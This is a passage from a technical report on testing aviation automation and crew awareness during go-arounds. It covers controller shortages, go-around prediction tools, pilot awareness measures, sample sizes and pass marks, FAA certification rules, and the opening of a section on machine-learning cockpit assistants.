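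The NTSB has not yet determined the cause at LaGuardia, and in any case two accidents can't show how often one controller manages both jobs without trouble. Homendy cites two experiments that measured parts of the problem. In a 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues, expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to notice abnormal events. In a 1989 study by Thackray and Touchstone, people in a simulated control room were slower to detect complex conflicts after more than 90 minutes on task. By her account, the first study concerned scanning and the second concerned time on task, so neither isolates the effect of removing a controller. A simulator team could measure that effect by keeping the traffic the same and closing one position.

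### Writing the shortage into the script

"Short-staffed" is too vague for a script, so the team has to specify what people say, or fail to say, at particular moments. The table lists these details for the go-around at the imaginary airport, where the controller should limit the climb to 2,500 feet as the aircraft passes 500 feet.

| Change | What happens in the script | What records or experiments show | What is inferred |
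|---|---|---|---|
| One person covers tower and ground | A fire truck asks to cross a taxiway, and the controller answers it before calling the aircraft | One controller spoke on both frequencies at LaGuardia | The crew gets the altitude limit later |
| No relief | A tired supervisor doesn't point out the traffic above | Detection slowed after 90 minutes in an experiment | The crew gets a later warning, or none |
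| Crowded frequency | Another call blocks the crew's readback, and the pilot monitoring has to repeat it | Calls blocked each other at Washington and LaGuardia | The pilot monitoring sets the panel later and reads the modes less |
| Late instruction | The altitude limit comes 12 seconds late | An order came 12 seconds late at Sydney, with a full tower | A shortage causes delays of similar length |
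| Slow handover | The approach controller takes 20 seconds to answer the priority line | None of these investigations timed such a delay | The crew climbs without knowing where to go next |

The late instruction affects the cockpit most directly. If the call comes 12 seconds late, the aircraft is already at 1,220 feet and the crew has 21 seconds to set the new altitude instead of 33. Only the fastest of the BEA's crews, which needed 20 seconds, would have finished in time. The rest would be in version B, still climbing. With a 14-second delay, none of the crews would have finished in time.

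A crowded frequency distracts the crew as well as delaying them. A pilot who gets no answer doesn't know whether the controller has heard, and every repeated call takes the pilot monitoring's attention off the display.

An airport can reduce radio crowding by giving some aircraft their own frequency, as Washington did with helicopters. But Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, points out that the helicopter and airliner crews could then hear the controller but not each other's calls. The reviewers should therefore note which transmissions each crew can hear, since a crew may hear a controller's answer without the question.

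The script also needs a column for the controller, beside those for the two pilots. At each step, the reviewers ask what the controller could know about the aircraft and the tower's own automation. As with wind and cloud, they should add changes one at a time before combining them.

The scenario should have heavy traffic. Gariel, Spieser and Frazzoli compared 2,155 go-arounds at San Francisco with 120,000 ordinary moments and found that, on average, about three more aircraft were inbound when a go-around happened (*On the Statistics and Predictability of Go-Arounds*, 2011). This is a correlation at one airport, but it suggests that go-arounds tend to happen when controllers are already busier.

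### How many controllers to leave out

The United States has about 6% fewer controllers than a decade ago and 10% more flights that depend on them, according to a government audit cited in *Why $148,000 pay can't fix the air traffic controller shortage* (John, 2026). That works out to 17% more flights per controller. The FAA hired a record 2,235 trainees in the 2026 fiscal year.

Press accounts differ widely on how many controllers the FAA still lacks. *FAA Breaks ATC Hiring Record, But More Work Remains* (Daleo, 2026) puts the agency hundreds below its target in August, while *Facing a decadeslong shortage* (Rogelberg) puts the shortfall at more than 3,000, presumably because they use different targets. *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief* (Ryan, 2026) reported that shortages were still affecting several major airports in June.

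Canada had just over 2,100 controllers in November 2026 and was short by about 170, or 7% to 8%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026). Delays due to the shortage had nevertheless fallen sharply, so headcount is a poor guide to what happens on a given day.

It is a worse guide to what happens in a given minute. At LaGuardia, the FAA found that two controllers had left an hour early on the night of the accident, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026). Taking 7% of the staff out of a simulated tower makes no sense anyway, so a team should choose from arrangements that real towers use:

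- A full tower, with every position staffed separately.
- Two positions combined while a spare controller is available, as at Washington. The test then includes whether anyone decides to split them.
- Two people running the whole tower at night when an emergency occupies one of them, as at LaGuardia.
- A trainee in the tower position with an instructor alongside. The FAA's record intake will probably make this more common.

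In the trainee arrangement, a tower can have enough people but nobody free to step in. ATSB's *Close proximity involving Boeing 737, VH-VZO and Airbus A330, VH-EBJ* (2023) describes another go-around at Sydney, in 2019, in which a 737 came within 0.42 nautical miles and 508 feet of a departing A330. The instructor had doubts about the trainee's plan but held back because the trainee was supposed to show they could work alone. The supervisor was busy doing a controller's job and learned about the go-around afterwards. The ATSB did not count the supervisor's absence as a contributing factor.

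### Warning the controller before the go-around

A controller who knew that a go-around was coming could prepare for it. In workshops between June and August 2022, Beller and colleagues tested what five controllers would do with such a warning. The controllers watched a simple simulated radar screen with one arriving and one departing aircraft, and gave instructions to a person who steered them. The arriving aircraft turned red 6, 4 or 2 nautical miles from the runway to show that a go-around was predicted. If the prediction was correct, the aircraft went around at 0.9 miles. If it was false, the aircraft would land unless the controller intervened.

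The study measured the distance between the aircraft, counted the controller's instructions and calls, and recorded whether the arrival landed and the departure used its planned gap.

| Run | Closest distance | Controller's actions | Actions with both aircraft in the air | Arrival lands | Departure uses its gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-around, no warning | 3.6 km | 6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Correct warning at 2 miles | 3.8 km | 6 | 3 | No | Yes |
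| Correct warning at 4 miles | 4.5 km | 4 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Correct warning at 6 miles | 5.5 km | 5 | 1 | No | No |
| Landing, no warning | – | 3 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| False warning at 2 miles | – | 3 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| False warning at 4 miles | 4.5 km | 4 | 1 | No | Yes |
| False warning at 6 miles | – | 3 | 0 | Yes | No |

Without a warning, the aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other with too little height between them. The rules require them to be either 3 miles apart or 300 metres apart in height. A warning at 2 miles made no real difference, because the controller had already cleared the departing aircraft for take-off when the arrival was 2.7 miles out. A warning at 4 or 6 miles kept the aircraft more than a kilometre apart in height and cut the controller's actions in the busiest phase from three to one.

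At 4 miles, the departing aircraft is already on the runway. The controllers chose to hold it there, which blocked the runway and forced them to order the arrival to go around. A false alarm therefore sends around an aircraft that would have landed. The controller gives the same instructions and sees the same flight paths as after a correct alarm, so controllers using the tool every day could hardly learn how often it is wrong at that distance.

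The cockpit crew wouldn't know either. The controller tells them the runway is blocked, which is true, but it is blocked because of a prediction about their own aircraft. Beller and colleagues treat such a false alarm as lost capacity and some extra work, and conclude that it doesn't harm safety. But their safety measures cover only the distance between aircraft, and they deliberately left out loss of control. The BEA's sixteen events are a good reason to count an unnecessary go-around as a risk to the crew flying it.

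The controllers saw predictions that the researchers had scripted, so the results don't depend on the tool's accuracy. For that, Beller and colleagues cite a test of the prediction program on 227,044 approaches to Munich, of which 646 ended in a go-around. Scaled to 100,000 approaches, with about 285 go-arounds, its performance comes to roughly this:

| Warning at | Time before the go-around | Go-arounds predicted | Go-arounds missed | False alarms |
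|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 29 s | 97 | 188 | 13 |
| 4 miles | 83 s | 60 | 225 | 9 |
| 6 miles | 136 s | 22 | 263 | 2 |

The times assume the simulation's approach speed of 135 knots and no wind. At 4 miles, where the warning helps most, false alarms are rare, at about one for every seven correct warnings. Misses are the bigger problem, because the program gives no warning before almost four out of five go-arounds at that distance.

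Beller and colleagues didn't simulate go-arounds that the tool fails to predict, because they assumed controllers would handle these as they would without the tool. That holds only if controllers keep watching as carefully as before. A tired controller with two positions might well take a yellow symbol to mean that the aircraft will land, and notice the go-around later than without any tool. Nobody has measured this for go-around predictions, but a team could do so by adding a go-around that the tool misses to the short-staffed script.

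The study didn't vary staffing or traffic, and Beller and colleagues say it leaves out human factors. It reports one result for each scenario, without giving the spread between controllers. The number of actions is also a poor measure of how well informed the controller is. The red symbol shows what will probably happen but not why, and a controller who doesn't know the reason can't pass it on to the crew or the approach controller.

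### Can automation replace the missing controller?

Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told *Fortune* in April 2026 that air traffic control is the biggest opportunity for AI in aviation. As John reports it, he was arguing for quicker and more efficient travel. Using automation to cover a staff shortage is a separate argument, and it has some merit. Software doesn't get tired after 90 minutes, and it can watch every aircraft at once. It can also take over work at the worst moment, as the 4-mile warning did when it removed two of the controller's three actions. Training people is slow, and the US government audit found that only about 2% of applicants qualify and finish.

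The weakness of the argument is that fewer people then have to supervise more automation, and they may have to step in just when they are busiest. LaGuardia had a system that tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground and sounds an alarm if two are likely to collide, but the alarm didn't sound on the night of the accident. The seven emergency vehicles had no transponders and stood close together, and their radar echoes kept merging. The screen showed two targets instead of seven, and the system couldn't form a reliable enough track to predict the collision.

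The emergency that occupied the second controller also brought out the vehicles that the system couldn't follow. The person and the automation failed as backups for the same reason, so adding up their separate reliabilities would have overstated safety. To work out that the alarm wouldn't sound, a controller working two frequencies would have had to count the trucks and remember how the system builds its tracks, which is a lot to expect.

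Another part of the automation did work. Red lights on the taxiway warned the truck's driver that the runway was in use, and they stayed on until about three seconds before the collision. The controller had cleared the truck, and the driver went past the lights.

When the conflict alarm sounded at Washington, the controller contacted the helicopter within two seconds and asked whether the crew had the airliner in sight. But he didn't give both crews the safety alert that the rules required, which Homendy explains partly by his workload. Responding to an alarm is itself a task, and an overloaded controller may do it badly. Wilson also notes that such alarms were common there and looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was, so controllers could become desensitised to them.

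Equipment can also fail everywhere at once. On 13 November 2026 a router fault caused intermittent radio and radar outages and led to a nationwide ground stop. Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, told Hurt (2026), in *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp*, that controllers had to diagnose the problem while getting 3,500 aircraft down safely. Daniels has an interest in arguing for more investment in controllers. Still, a tower that has cut its staff to match what the automation can do when it works well would have nobody to spare during such an outage. If a tool lets one controller handle Washington's twelve aircraft instead of two sharing them, that controller is still responsible for all twelve when the tool stops working.

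Some changes avoid the problem by removing the task. After the 2019 incident, Australia's air traffic service redesigned the go-around routes from that runway at Sydney to make them more likely to keep clear of departing aircraft. Such routes help even if no controller or computer notices anything. *Low Level Go-around* acknowledges that designers can't always find such a route, but they should look for one before adding another alarm.

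For the tasks that remain, a team can test the claim directly by running the go-around three times, first with a full tower and no tool, then with one fewer controller and the tool working, and then with one fewer controller and the tool silently missing the go-around. If the short-staffed tower does as well as the full one only while the tool works, the tool has made the controller less busy but has not replaced the missing colleague. The team should also stop each run and ask the remaining controller what the tool can currently detect, since a controller who doesn't know that can't tell when to stop relying on it.

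## Testing with pilots and deciding whether the design passes

Testers can measure what a controller knows by stopping a run to ask what a tool can detect, and they can do the same with pilots. A cockpit display needs this kind of test because inspectors overestimate what people notice, and a mathematical check assumes that people notice everything. Billman and colleagues therefore want designers to start testing with people as soon as there is something to use, long before a simulator is ready.

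### From still pictures to a real aircraft

The simplest test uses only still images. The team shows a pilot an image of the invented display from the paper inspection for a few seconds, hides it, and asks whether the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude. Twenty images, half with the altitude in blue and half in amber, might take a quarter of an hour, and the team can make them with presentation software. The team has to hide each image quickly because almost everyone would answer correctly with unlimited time. For simple questions about legibility, the participants don't have to be pilots.

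A desktop prototype adds movement and a second task. The participant might set altitudes on a mock panel while V/S (vertical speed) replaces OP CLB (open climb) elsewhere on the screen. If participants know that a question about the mode is coming, the test shows how easily they can find the mode when they look for it. To test whether the change attracts their attention, the team has to avoid warning them about the question. This is the harder test, and version B of the go-around script depends on it.

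| Stage | What the participant works with | What it can reveal about the go-around | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | Screens shown for a few seconds | Whether pilots understand that amber means the aircraft won't level off there | Whether they would look at the altitude at all |
| Desktop prototype | Moving screens and a few working controls | Whether a pilot who is busy with the panel notices V/S | How two pilots share the work |
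| Full simulator | A whole cockpit, a second pilot and a controller | Whether a surprised crew understands the situation in time | Bodily illusions and the effects of a long day |
| Flight test | The finished aircraft | Whether it behaves as it did in the simulator | Most questions about awareness |

In a simulator, the team can run many short pieces of flight that start just before the event, or a few complete flights. Short pieces produce more data, but the pilots soon know that something is about to happen. In a complete flight, an autothrottle that disconnects after forty quiet minutes can surprise them. Pilots may also do better when fresh in a short session than they would at work. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, cite research in which performance on a monitoring task fell within 15 minutes, whereas US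 airline pilots can be on duty for up to 14 hours.

Flight test is the wrong place to look for faults in a display, because changes are very expensive by then and the designers have fewer of them to choose from. Testers would not deliberately repeat the A319's full-thrust descent with its flaps retracted, and they cannot schedule wind shear. For safety, the pilots are test pilots, and they can't report a mode change they didn't notice. Billman and colleagues want flight tests to confirm that the finished aircraft behaves like the design that has already passed, and to cover points where people doubt the simulator's realism. They also want an observer on board with a list of the events and responses to record.

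### Asking pilots during the task

Billman and colleagues consider asking pilots questions on the spot a good way to find out what they are aware of. They suggest asking about the current state, what produced it, what will happen if nobody acts, and what the pilot could do to get a different result. These are in effect the walkthrough's four questions.

The most useful question is "What will happen next?", because a pilot can't answer it by reading a code aloud. In version B, the pilot monitoring sets 2,500 feet too late, and the guidance keeps the aircraft climbing. A pilot who answers "we'll keep climbing" has understood the display, not just read "V/S" from it. Mumaw and colleagues argue that skilled pilots monitor by comparing each reading with the value they expect, so a pilot who predicts wrongly is also checking the display against the wrong value.

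One of the two established ways to ask is SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique), in which the evaluator stops the simulation, hides the displays and asks questions. For version B, the evaluator could stop five seconds after the pilot monitoring sets the altitude and have both pilots write down, separately, whether the aircraft will level off. SAGAT normally samples questions from the whole situation, including traffic and weather, but Billman and colleagues advise teams testing a single device to ask only about information the device is meant to provide. The evaluator must also keep the questions few, because pilots quickly forget what was on a hidden screen. The main drawback is that nobody finds out what the crew would have done next.

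In SPAM (Situation Present Assessment Method), the evaluator asks a question while the displays stay visible and times the answer. A pilot who already knows the answer responds almost at once, while one who has to look takes longer. Response time is a good measure of how easily pilots can get information from a display. However, the question may prompt the pilot to look at the mode display and so correct the misunderstanding. After asking it, the team can't use the rest of the run to judge whether the crew would have noticed unaided.

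With both methods, the pilot also learns what the evaluator cares about. Billman and colleagues warn that the first, unexpected question measures normal performance, while later questions about the same thing measure the best the pilot can do. One remedy is for the evaluator to build the question into the pilot's job. If the controller gives an altitude limit that the aircraft can no longer meet, an informed crew will reply "unable", and the evaluator can time the reply. The evaluator can also ask pilots to think aloud, which barely disturbs most tasks but in a go-around would compete with the radio and the crew's standard calls.

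### Actions that only an informed pilot would take

An evaluator can avoid asking questions by watching for an action that pilots always take when they know a particular fact and never take otherwise. In version B, that action would be selecting a mode that descends or levelling off by hand against the flight director. The action counts only if the pilot takes it before the altitude warning sounds or the controller speaks up, because a pilot who responds to either may still not have noticed the mode.

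Choosing good actions of this kind takes some thought. On the A319 with its flaps retracted, disconnecting the autopilot shows that the pilot has noticed the descent, but not that the pilot knows its cause. A pilot who says "flaps" and checks whether the speed is low enough to extend them has probably understood the cause.

Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether pilots would detect a wrong mode. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated approaches by commanding an angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended much too fast. Ten of the twelve failed to detect this before the aircraft was significantly off the glide path, although they had a head-up display and the ordinary instruments.

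Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, suggest that appropriate control actions may be the "gold standard", because a pilot who acts correctly has usually noticed, understood and predicted correctly. Inaction is harder to interpret, because the pilot may not have noticed, or may have noticed without knowing what to do. The evaluators therefore need to test the pilots' knowledge after the run.

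### Recall, eye movements and self-ratings

Asking pilots afterwards what they noticed is easy and doesn't interrupt the scenario, but their answers can be wrong. They may forget things they noticed, or work out what must have been on the screen and then remember seeing it. After version B, a pilot who has watched the aircraft climb through 2,500 feet may sincerely remember seeing V/S appear, even if they missed it. Because the errors go both ways, the evaluators can't correct for them. Interviews are still useful for finding out why a pilot did something.

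Eye tracking shows where a pilot looked, but people can look straight at something they don't expect and fail to see it. Mumaw and colleagues mention the crew of Spanair flight 5022, who ran the correct checklist and still did not notice that the flaps were wrongly set for take-off. A pilot may also look at one thing while listening to a complicated radio call, or notice a moving altitude scale without looking directly at it. Eye tracking is better for comparing designs, for example to see whether pilots look sooner at an amber altitude than at a box around V/S. Never looking at a code is also fairly good evidence that a pilot didn't know about it.

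Self-ratings are a less direct measure of whether pilots know what the automation is doing. Pilots rate how aware they felt on questionnaires such as SART (Situational Awareness Rating Technique), but a pilot who missed a mode change has no reason to give a low score. Heart rate and similar measurements may show stress or workload, but a calm pilot can be wrong about the mode.

All of this evidence has some value alongside a direct measure. Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022) recommend several complementary measures for new US Army helicopter technology in *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*. An experiment in a Boeing 747-400 simulator shows what combining measures can add.

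### What airline pilots missed on aircraft they knew

The 747-400 experiment followed earlier work on what pilots know about their automation. Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University describe that work in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993). They first examined pilots' experiences with the flight management system in airline service, then placed events in a simulated flight to test what pilots knew about the system and whether they were keeping track of it. They insisted on experienced participants and realistic tasks because a simple laboratory problem may leave out the part that causes trouble in a cockpit. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but they had gaps in their knowledge that could matter in unusual, urgent ones.

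A test that uses only standard situations would miss such gaps. The gaps also make every awareness test harder to interpret, because a pilot who doesn't know what a mode does gains little from a display that shows it clearly. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) explains how the gaps arise. Airlines taught pilots to use the basic functions and expected them to learn the rest on the job, where they had no teacher and got little feedback on the system's state. Pilots ended up with a limited set of procedures and no framework for reasoning about anything else.

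Mumaw worked at Boeing, which ran the 747-400 experiment with NASA and the University of Illinois. The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines who flew only the 747-400. Each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with real checklists, an experimenter as the second pilot, and a controller speaking from another room. The script included a runway change, a changed cruising altitude, instructions that took the aircraft off its programmed path, and a failed glideslope. Three times, the researchers made the mode display show something false. They recorded the pilots' actions and eye movements, and tested their knowledge afterwards.

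Mumaw and Billman report one result in detail. During the cruise, the aircraft was in VNAV ALT, a mode that holds altitude, when it needed to be in VNAV PTH, which follows the planned descent. Left in VNAV ALT, it would fly past the point where it should start descending. Only 4 of the 20 pilots got the aircraft into the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at "VNAV ALT" but did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and didn't understand why.

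With an eye tracker alone, testers would have counted those nine pilots as having checked the mode, and with only a count of actions they would have grouped all 16 together, although the pilots seem to have had at least two different problems. Seven apparently never looked at the wrong mode, so a more noticeable display might have helped them. The nine who looked needed to know what VNAV ALT would do, which calls for training or a display that shows the mode's consequence as well as its name. The knowledge test also helps testers interpret inaction. Billman and colleagues note that in a noteworthy number of cases the participants did not know what they should have done, so their inaction didn't prove that they had failed to notice.

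Throughout the flight, the pilots watched speed, altitude and other basic values much more than the mode displays. They often failed to check modes they had selected and missed changes the automation made on its own. But an experimenter sat in the other seat, so nobody was there to catch a pilot's mistakes. The result of 16 out of 20 therefore applies to individual pilots and is probably too pessimistic for crews.

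A team could combine the measures for version B in the same way. The last column is a starting point for the investigation, since other explanations are possible.

| Looked at V/S | Predicted the continued climb | Knew the rule when asked afterwards | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The change doesn't attract attention |
| Yes | No | No | Training, or a rule too obscure to remember |
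| Yes | No | Yes | The code doesn't remind pilots of the rule in time |
| Yes | Yes, but didn't act | Yes | Too much else to do, or no obvious way out |

### Two go-around procedures compared

A team can also change the crew's procedure instead of the display. Schmidt, Kerkoub Kourdali and Nixon (2021), in *Evaluating process-based and crew-centred approaches to procedure design in aviation*, compared Airbus's go-around procedure with one of their own in an A320 simulator at the German Aerospace Centre.

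The new procedure delays the first flap change so the pilot monitoring can watch the climb. After that, the pilot monitoring moves the flaps and gear without waiting for the pilot flying's orders, and reports each change. If the controller gives new instructions, the pilot monitoring may set the panel first and move the flaps and gear later.

Three crews flew three kinds of go-around with each procedure. In one, the crew followed the published route. In another, the go-around began as the wheels touched the runway. In the third, the controller changed the heading by 20 degrees and halved the level-off altitude. After each run, both pilots rated their workload from 1 to 10 for three parts of the manoeuvre.

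| Workload rating | Standard procedure | New procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3, satisfactory | 65% | 73% |
| 4–6, tolerable | 22% | 20% |
| 7 or more, not tolerable | 13% | 7% |

The ratings were lower mainly in the go-around with changed instructions. The difference between 13% and 7% is less solid than it looks. Six pilots each rated three parts of three go-arounds, giving 54 ratings for each procedure, so 13% is about seven ratings and 7% is about four.

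The heading results are more relevant to awareness. When the instructions changed under the standard procedure, two of the three crews flew the wrong heading because they had set the autopilot modes incorrectly. Under the new procedure, the crews deviated only slightly. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that pilots who had to put off setting the panel may have forgotten part of the job, which is plausible and fits what happened in the BEA's simulators. But even if the procedures were equally good, and each of the two crews was bound to make its mistake under one of them, both mistakes would fall under the standard procedure by chance one time in four. Each crew also met the changed instructions twice, so the changes can't have been equally surprising both times.

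The new procedure may have left the pilot flying less well informed. Every crew retracted the flaps too early at least once with each procedure. In the standard procedure, the exchange of orders and replies quickly exposed the mistake. In the new one, the pilot flying could have called "hold flaps", but nobody did. Two of the pilots monitoring also mixed tasks from different blocks of the procedure, and pilots said that this made the other pilot's actions hard to predict. Schmidt and colleagues had foreseen this drawback and report it, but they measured only workload and performance. They did not ask the pilot flying what the flaps were doing or what would happen next. Freezing the simulation at that point to ask would have shown whether the lower workload came with reduced awareness.

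### Who should take the test

One of Schmidt and colleagues' three crews consisted of test pilots. The paper doesn't identify the two crews that flew the wrong heading, but if the test pilots flew the correct one, both airline crews failed.

Manufacturers have good reasons to use test pilots, who are available, can describe a problem precisely, and can judge whether less skilled pilots will find an aircraft hard to handle. Billman and colleagues accept that last point but deny that test pilots can judge other pilots' awareness in the same way. People are poor judges of what they have noticed, and worse at guessing what somebody else would notice. A highly skilled pilot may also make up for a bad display without realising it. A manufacturer's own pilots also know the new display too well.

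The participants should therefore be line pilots, who fly for airlines in ordinary service, with the same training that customers' pilots will get. Billman and colleagues also want the sample to include less experienced pilots and others likely to have difficulty, because these pilots reveal problems sooner. Such a sample overestimates the average failure rate, which seems better than underestimating it.

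### Setting the pass mark

Before testing the first pilot, the team has to decide what counts as passing. Otherwise they will be tempted to look at the slowest response and decide that it was quick enough.

Billman and colleagues give the example of requiring 95% of pilots to respond appropriately within 120 seconds when a mode becomes inappropriate. They prefer this to requiring an average of 60 seconds. To see why, suppose that 18 pilots respond in 20 seconds and two take 400. The average is 58 seconds, so the design meets the 60-second requirement even though one pilot in ten has been flying in the wrong mode for more than six minutes. It fails the 95% requirement because only 90% responded within 120 seconds.

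The time limit has to come from the scenario. The 120 seconds might suit the cruise, but a whole go-around in the BEA's study lasted about 90 seconds. In version B, the aircraft is at 2,800 feet and climbing 60 feet a second when V/S appears. If the traffic above is crossing at 4,500 feet, the aircraft reaches that height in 28 seconds. A crew that needs 15 seconds to choose another mode and stop the climb therefore has at most 13 seconds to realise that it must. Ten seconds would be a reasonable pass mark, measured to when the crew says it must stop the climb or starts to level off.

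Another option is to require the new display to do at least as well as the one it replaces. This is easier to agree on, and comparing the two displays cancels out some effects of the simulator's unrealistic features. But if most pilots miss a wrong mode with the old display, the new one could pass even though most pilots still miss it.

### How many pilots are enough

A clean result from a few pilots proves very little. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent pilots all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that chance drops to 5%:

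p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Pilots tested, no failures | True failure rate could still be | Chance that a design failing one pilot in ten gets the same clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 12 | 22% | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 4% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

To show with the usual 95% confidence that at least 95% of pilots would pass, a team needs to test 59 pilots with no failures. To allow for one failure, it must plan for 93 pilots from the start.

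The formula assumes that the pilots are independent, but two pilots in one cockpit can alert or mislead each other. Thirty pilots flying as 15 crews therefore count as only 15 in the formula, and the bound rises from 9.5% to 18%. Ten runs by one pilot don't count as ten pilots either. The bound also applies only to the scenario tested, however many pilots fly it.

Showing that a design fails can take far fewer pilots than showing that it passes. Ten of Johnson and Pritchett's twelve pilots did not notice the wrong mode, and by the same kind of calculation the true rate in that situation was very probably above 56%. Small groups are also good at finding common problems while the design is still changing. If a problem affects one pilot in three, a test with five pilots has an 87% chance of revealing it. When only some of a small group have trouble, the result can be nearly useless as an estimate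 of the true rate. Billman and colleagues ask what to make of a test in which one of four crews has trouble. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to 81%, so the sensible response is to find out what went wrong in that cockpit.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the manufacturer tested repeatedly to get it. Suppose a design fails one pilot in ten, and the manufacturer tests it on three separate groups of 12 pilots, making changes between tests that don't help. The chance that no pilot fails in at least one of the three tests is 63%, so the regulator should see the results of every test.

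Testing fifty-nine crews in a full simulator would be very expensive. Billman and colleagues suggest a short, focused test with many pilots for a critical question, and a longer, broader test with fewer. Fifty-nine pilots could each spend ten minutes with a desktop prototype, for a total of about ten hours. Twelve crews could then fly the complete scenario in the simulator. Even if all twelve succeed, the true failure rate could still be 22%, so the simulator sessions would mainly catch serious problems that couldn't arise in the desktop test.

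### What the US rules require

The US rule that comes closest to requiring an informed crew is 14 CFR 25.1302, which the FAA adopted in 2013. It covers equipment that airliner pilots operate from their seats. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, has to show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely do every task it is meant for. In outline, the rule requires:

- the controls and information needed for those tasks, in a clear form that pilots can use as quickly and as often as the tasks demand;
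- awareness of the effects of the crew's own actions on the aircraft or its systems, where safe operation depends on it;
- behaviour that is "predictable and unambiguous" and allows the crew to intervene;
- as far as practicable, ways for the crew to manage the errors that pilots are likely to make.

Three of the walkthrough's four questions have a fairly clear basis here. The requirement for predictable behaviour covers what the automation will do next, and the requirement that the crew be able to intervene covers what would make it change. In version B, the crew's own setting changes the mode, so the requirement for awareness of effects applies. That requirement doesn't cover mode changes the automation makes by itself, but another rule, 25.1329, requires autopilots and flight directors to indicate the current mode, armed modes, transitions and reversions. The question "why" has the weakest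 basis. An applicant could argue that pilots don't need to know the reason to do the task, though the A319 crew's experience is a good reason to think they sometimes do.

An FAA advisory circular, AC 25.1302-1, describes acceptable ways to show compliance with the rule, from comparison with an approved design to analysis, simulator evaluations and flight tests. It recommends closer scrutiny of equipment that is novel, complex or highly integrated with other systems. It doesn't specify how quickly pilots must notice a mode change or how many pilots to test. Billman and colleagues find the rule and the circular somewhat abstract, and reported in 2019 that nobody had established a consistent way to apply them. The FAA wrote the rule for equipment whose behaviour designers can specify in advance, so software that learns from data raises further questions.

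The applicant and the FAA therefore have much to negotiate, including which problems deserve a test, which results count, and how good is good enough. Billman and colleagues point out that a well-designed prototype test could settle an issue for certification if both sides accept the test. They leave open how much credit an applicant should get for early tests. Credit would give manufacturers a reason to test early, but it would also make the FAA more dependent on tests it did not run. At the time of their report, applicants did the early evaluation and the FAA did the final flight tests, so the FAA's own pilots evaluated the design at the stage when awareness problems are hardest to see. The FAA also had few human factors specialists to send to earlier evaluations.

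An agreement made before testing would reduce the room for argument later. For the invented go-around display, it might look like this:

| Point to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Participants | Line pilots from several airlines, including recently qualified ones; nobody who worked on the display |
| Desktop test | 59 pilots each judge, in one unannounced trial, whether the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude |
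| Desktop pass mark | All 59 answer correctly within ten seconds |
| Simulator test | 12 crews fly version B during a longer flight, without knowing what the test is about |
| Simulator pass mark | Every crew says or shows within ten seconds of V/S appearing that the aircraft won't level off |
| If anyone fails | Find the cause, change the design, and repeat the test with new pilots |
| Reporting | The FAA receives every attempt, with recordings |

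The agreement should also state that crews who set the altitude early enough to get version A don't count towards the twelve.

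## Testing assistants built on machine learning

The tests so far rely on written rules. For example, V/S replaces OP CLB whenever a pilot sets the altitude too late, because an engineer designed the guidance that way. An assistant built on machine learning has no such rule to look up. Its developers give a program thousands of past examples, such as recorded approaches labelled stable or unstable, and the program adjusts a large set of numbers until its output mostly matches the labels.

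Causse, reviewing assistants for pilots and controllers, writes that they are meant to amplify human control, whereas automation is meant to replace it. With an assistant, the crew still makes the decision, so it needs a way to tell good advice from bad.

### What a trained model changes

In a paper walkthrough, the scriptwriter fills in the automation's column from the mode logic. With a trained model, the scriptwriter can run the model on the script's inputs and record its output, but that doesn't show what the model would do if the airspeed were 5 knots higher. A mathematical check of the display can also search little beyond the simple software that turns the model's output into a message.

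Assistants built on machine learning often display a message when the model's score, between 0 and 1, crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, two approaches that score 0.951 and 0.949 might look identical to the crew, but only the first triggers the message.

Updates cause a different problem, because retraining a model may change its advice in thousands of situations that can't be summarized for pilots. By contrast, when Airbus planned to let the go-around modes engage with the flaps retracted, it could explain the change in a sentence. After a model is retrained, a pilot who has learned to ignore a certain kind of false alarm may ignore a good warning. Developers can at least run the old and new versions on the same recorded flights and list those where the advice differs, which also gives the scriptwriter new scenarios.

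Nobody can list everything a trained model might do, but reviewers can group its advice by how it relates to the facts. The advice can be right, miss a hazard, raise a false alarm, change at a bad moment, or have no sound basis, and a walkthrough can cover all five cases.

### Three properties and the questions they raise

SafeTeam, a European research project on digital assistants in aviation, wrote *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) for designers with little training in human factors. Designers using its method break the existing work into tasks, redraw the tasks with the assistant included, and then list what could go wrong in each task that has changed. The method draws on an earlier one, Coactive Design, which treats people and machines as depending on each other's actions.

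| Property | Meaning | Question at each step of a go-around |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The crew can see the assistant's status, what it is working from and what it is about to do | Can the crew see the current advice, how recent it is and which data it uses? |
| Predictability | The crew can anticipate the assistant well enough to plan around it | Can the crew tell what would change the advice, and when it is likely to be wrong? |
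| Directability | The crew can guide, correct or overrule the assistant | Can the crew reject the advice, and do they know what happens if they do? |

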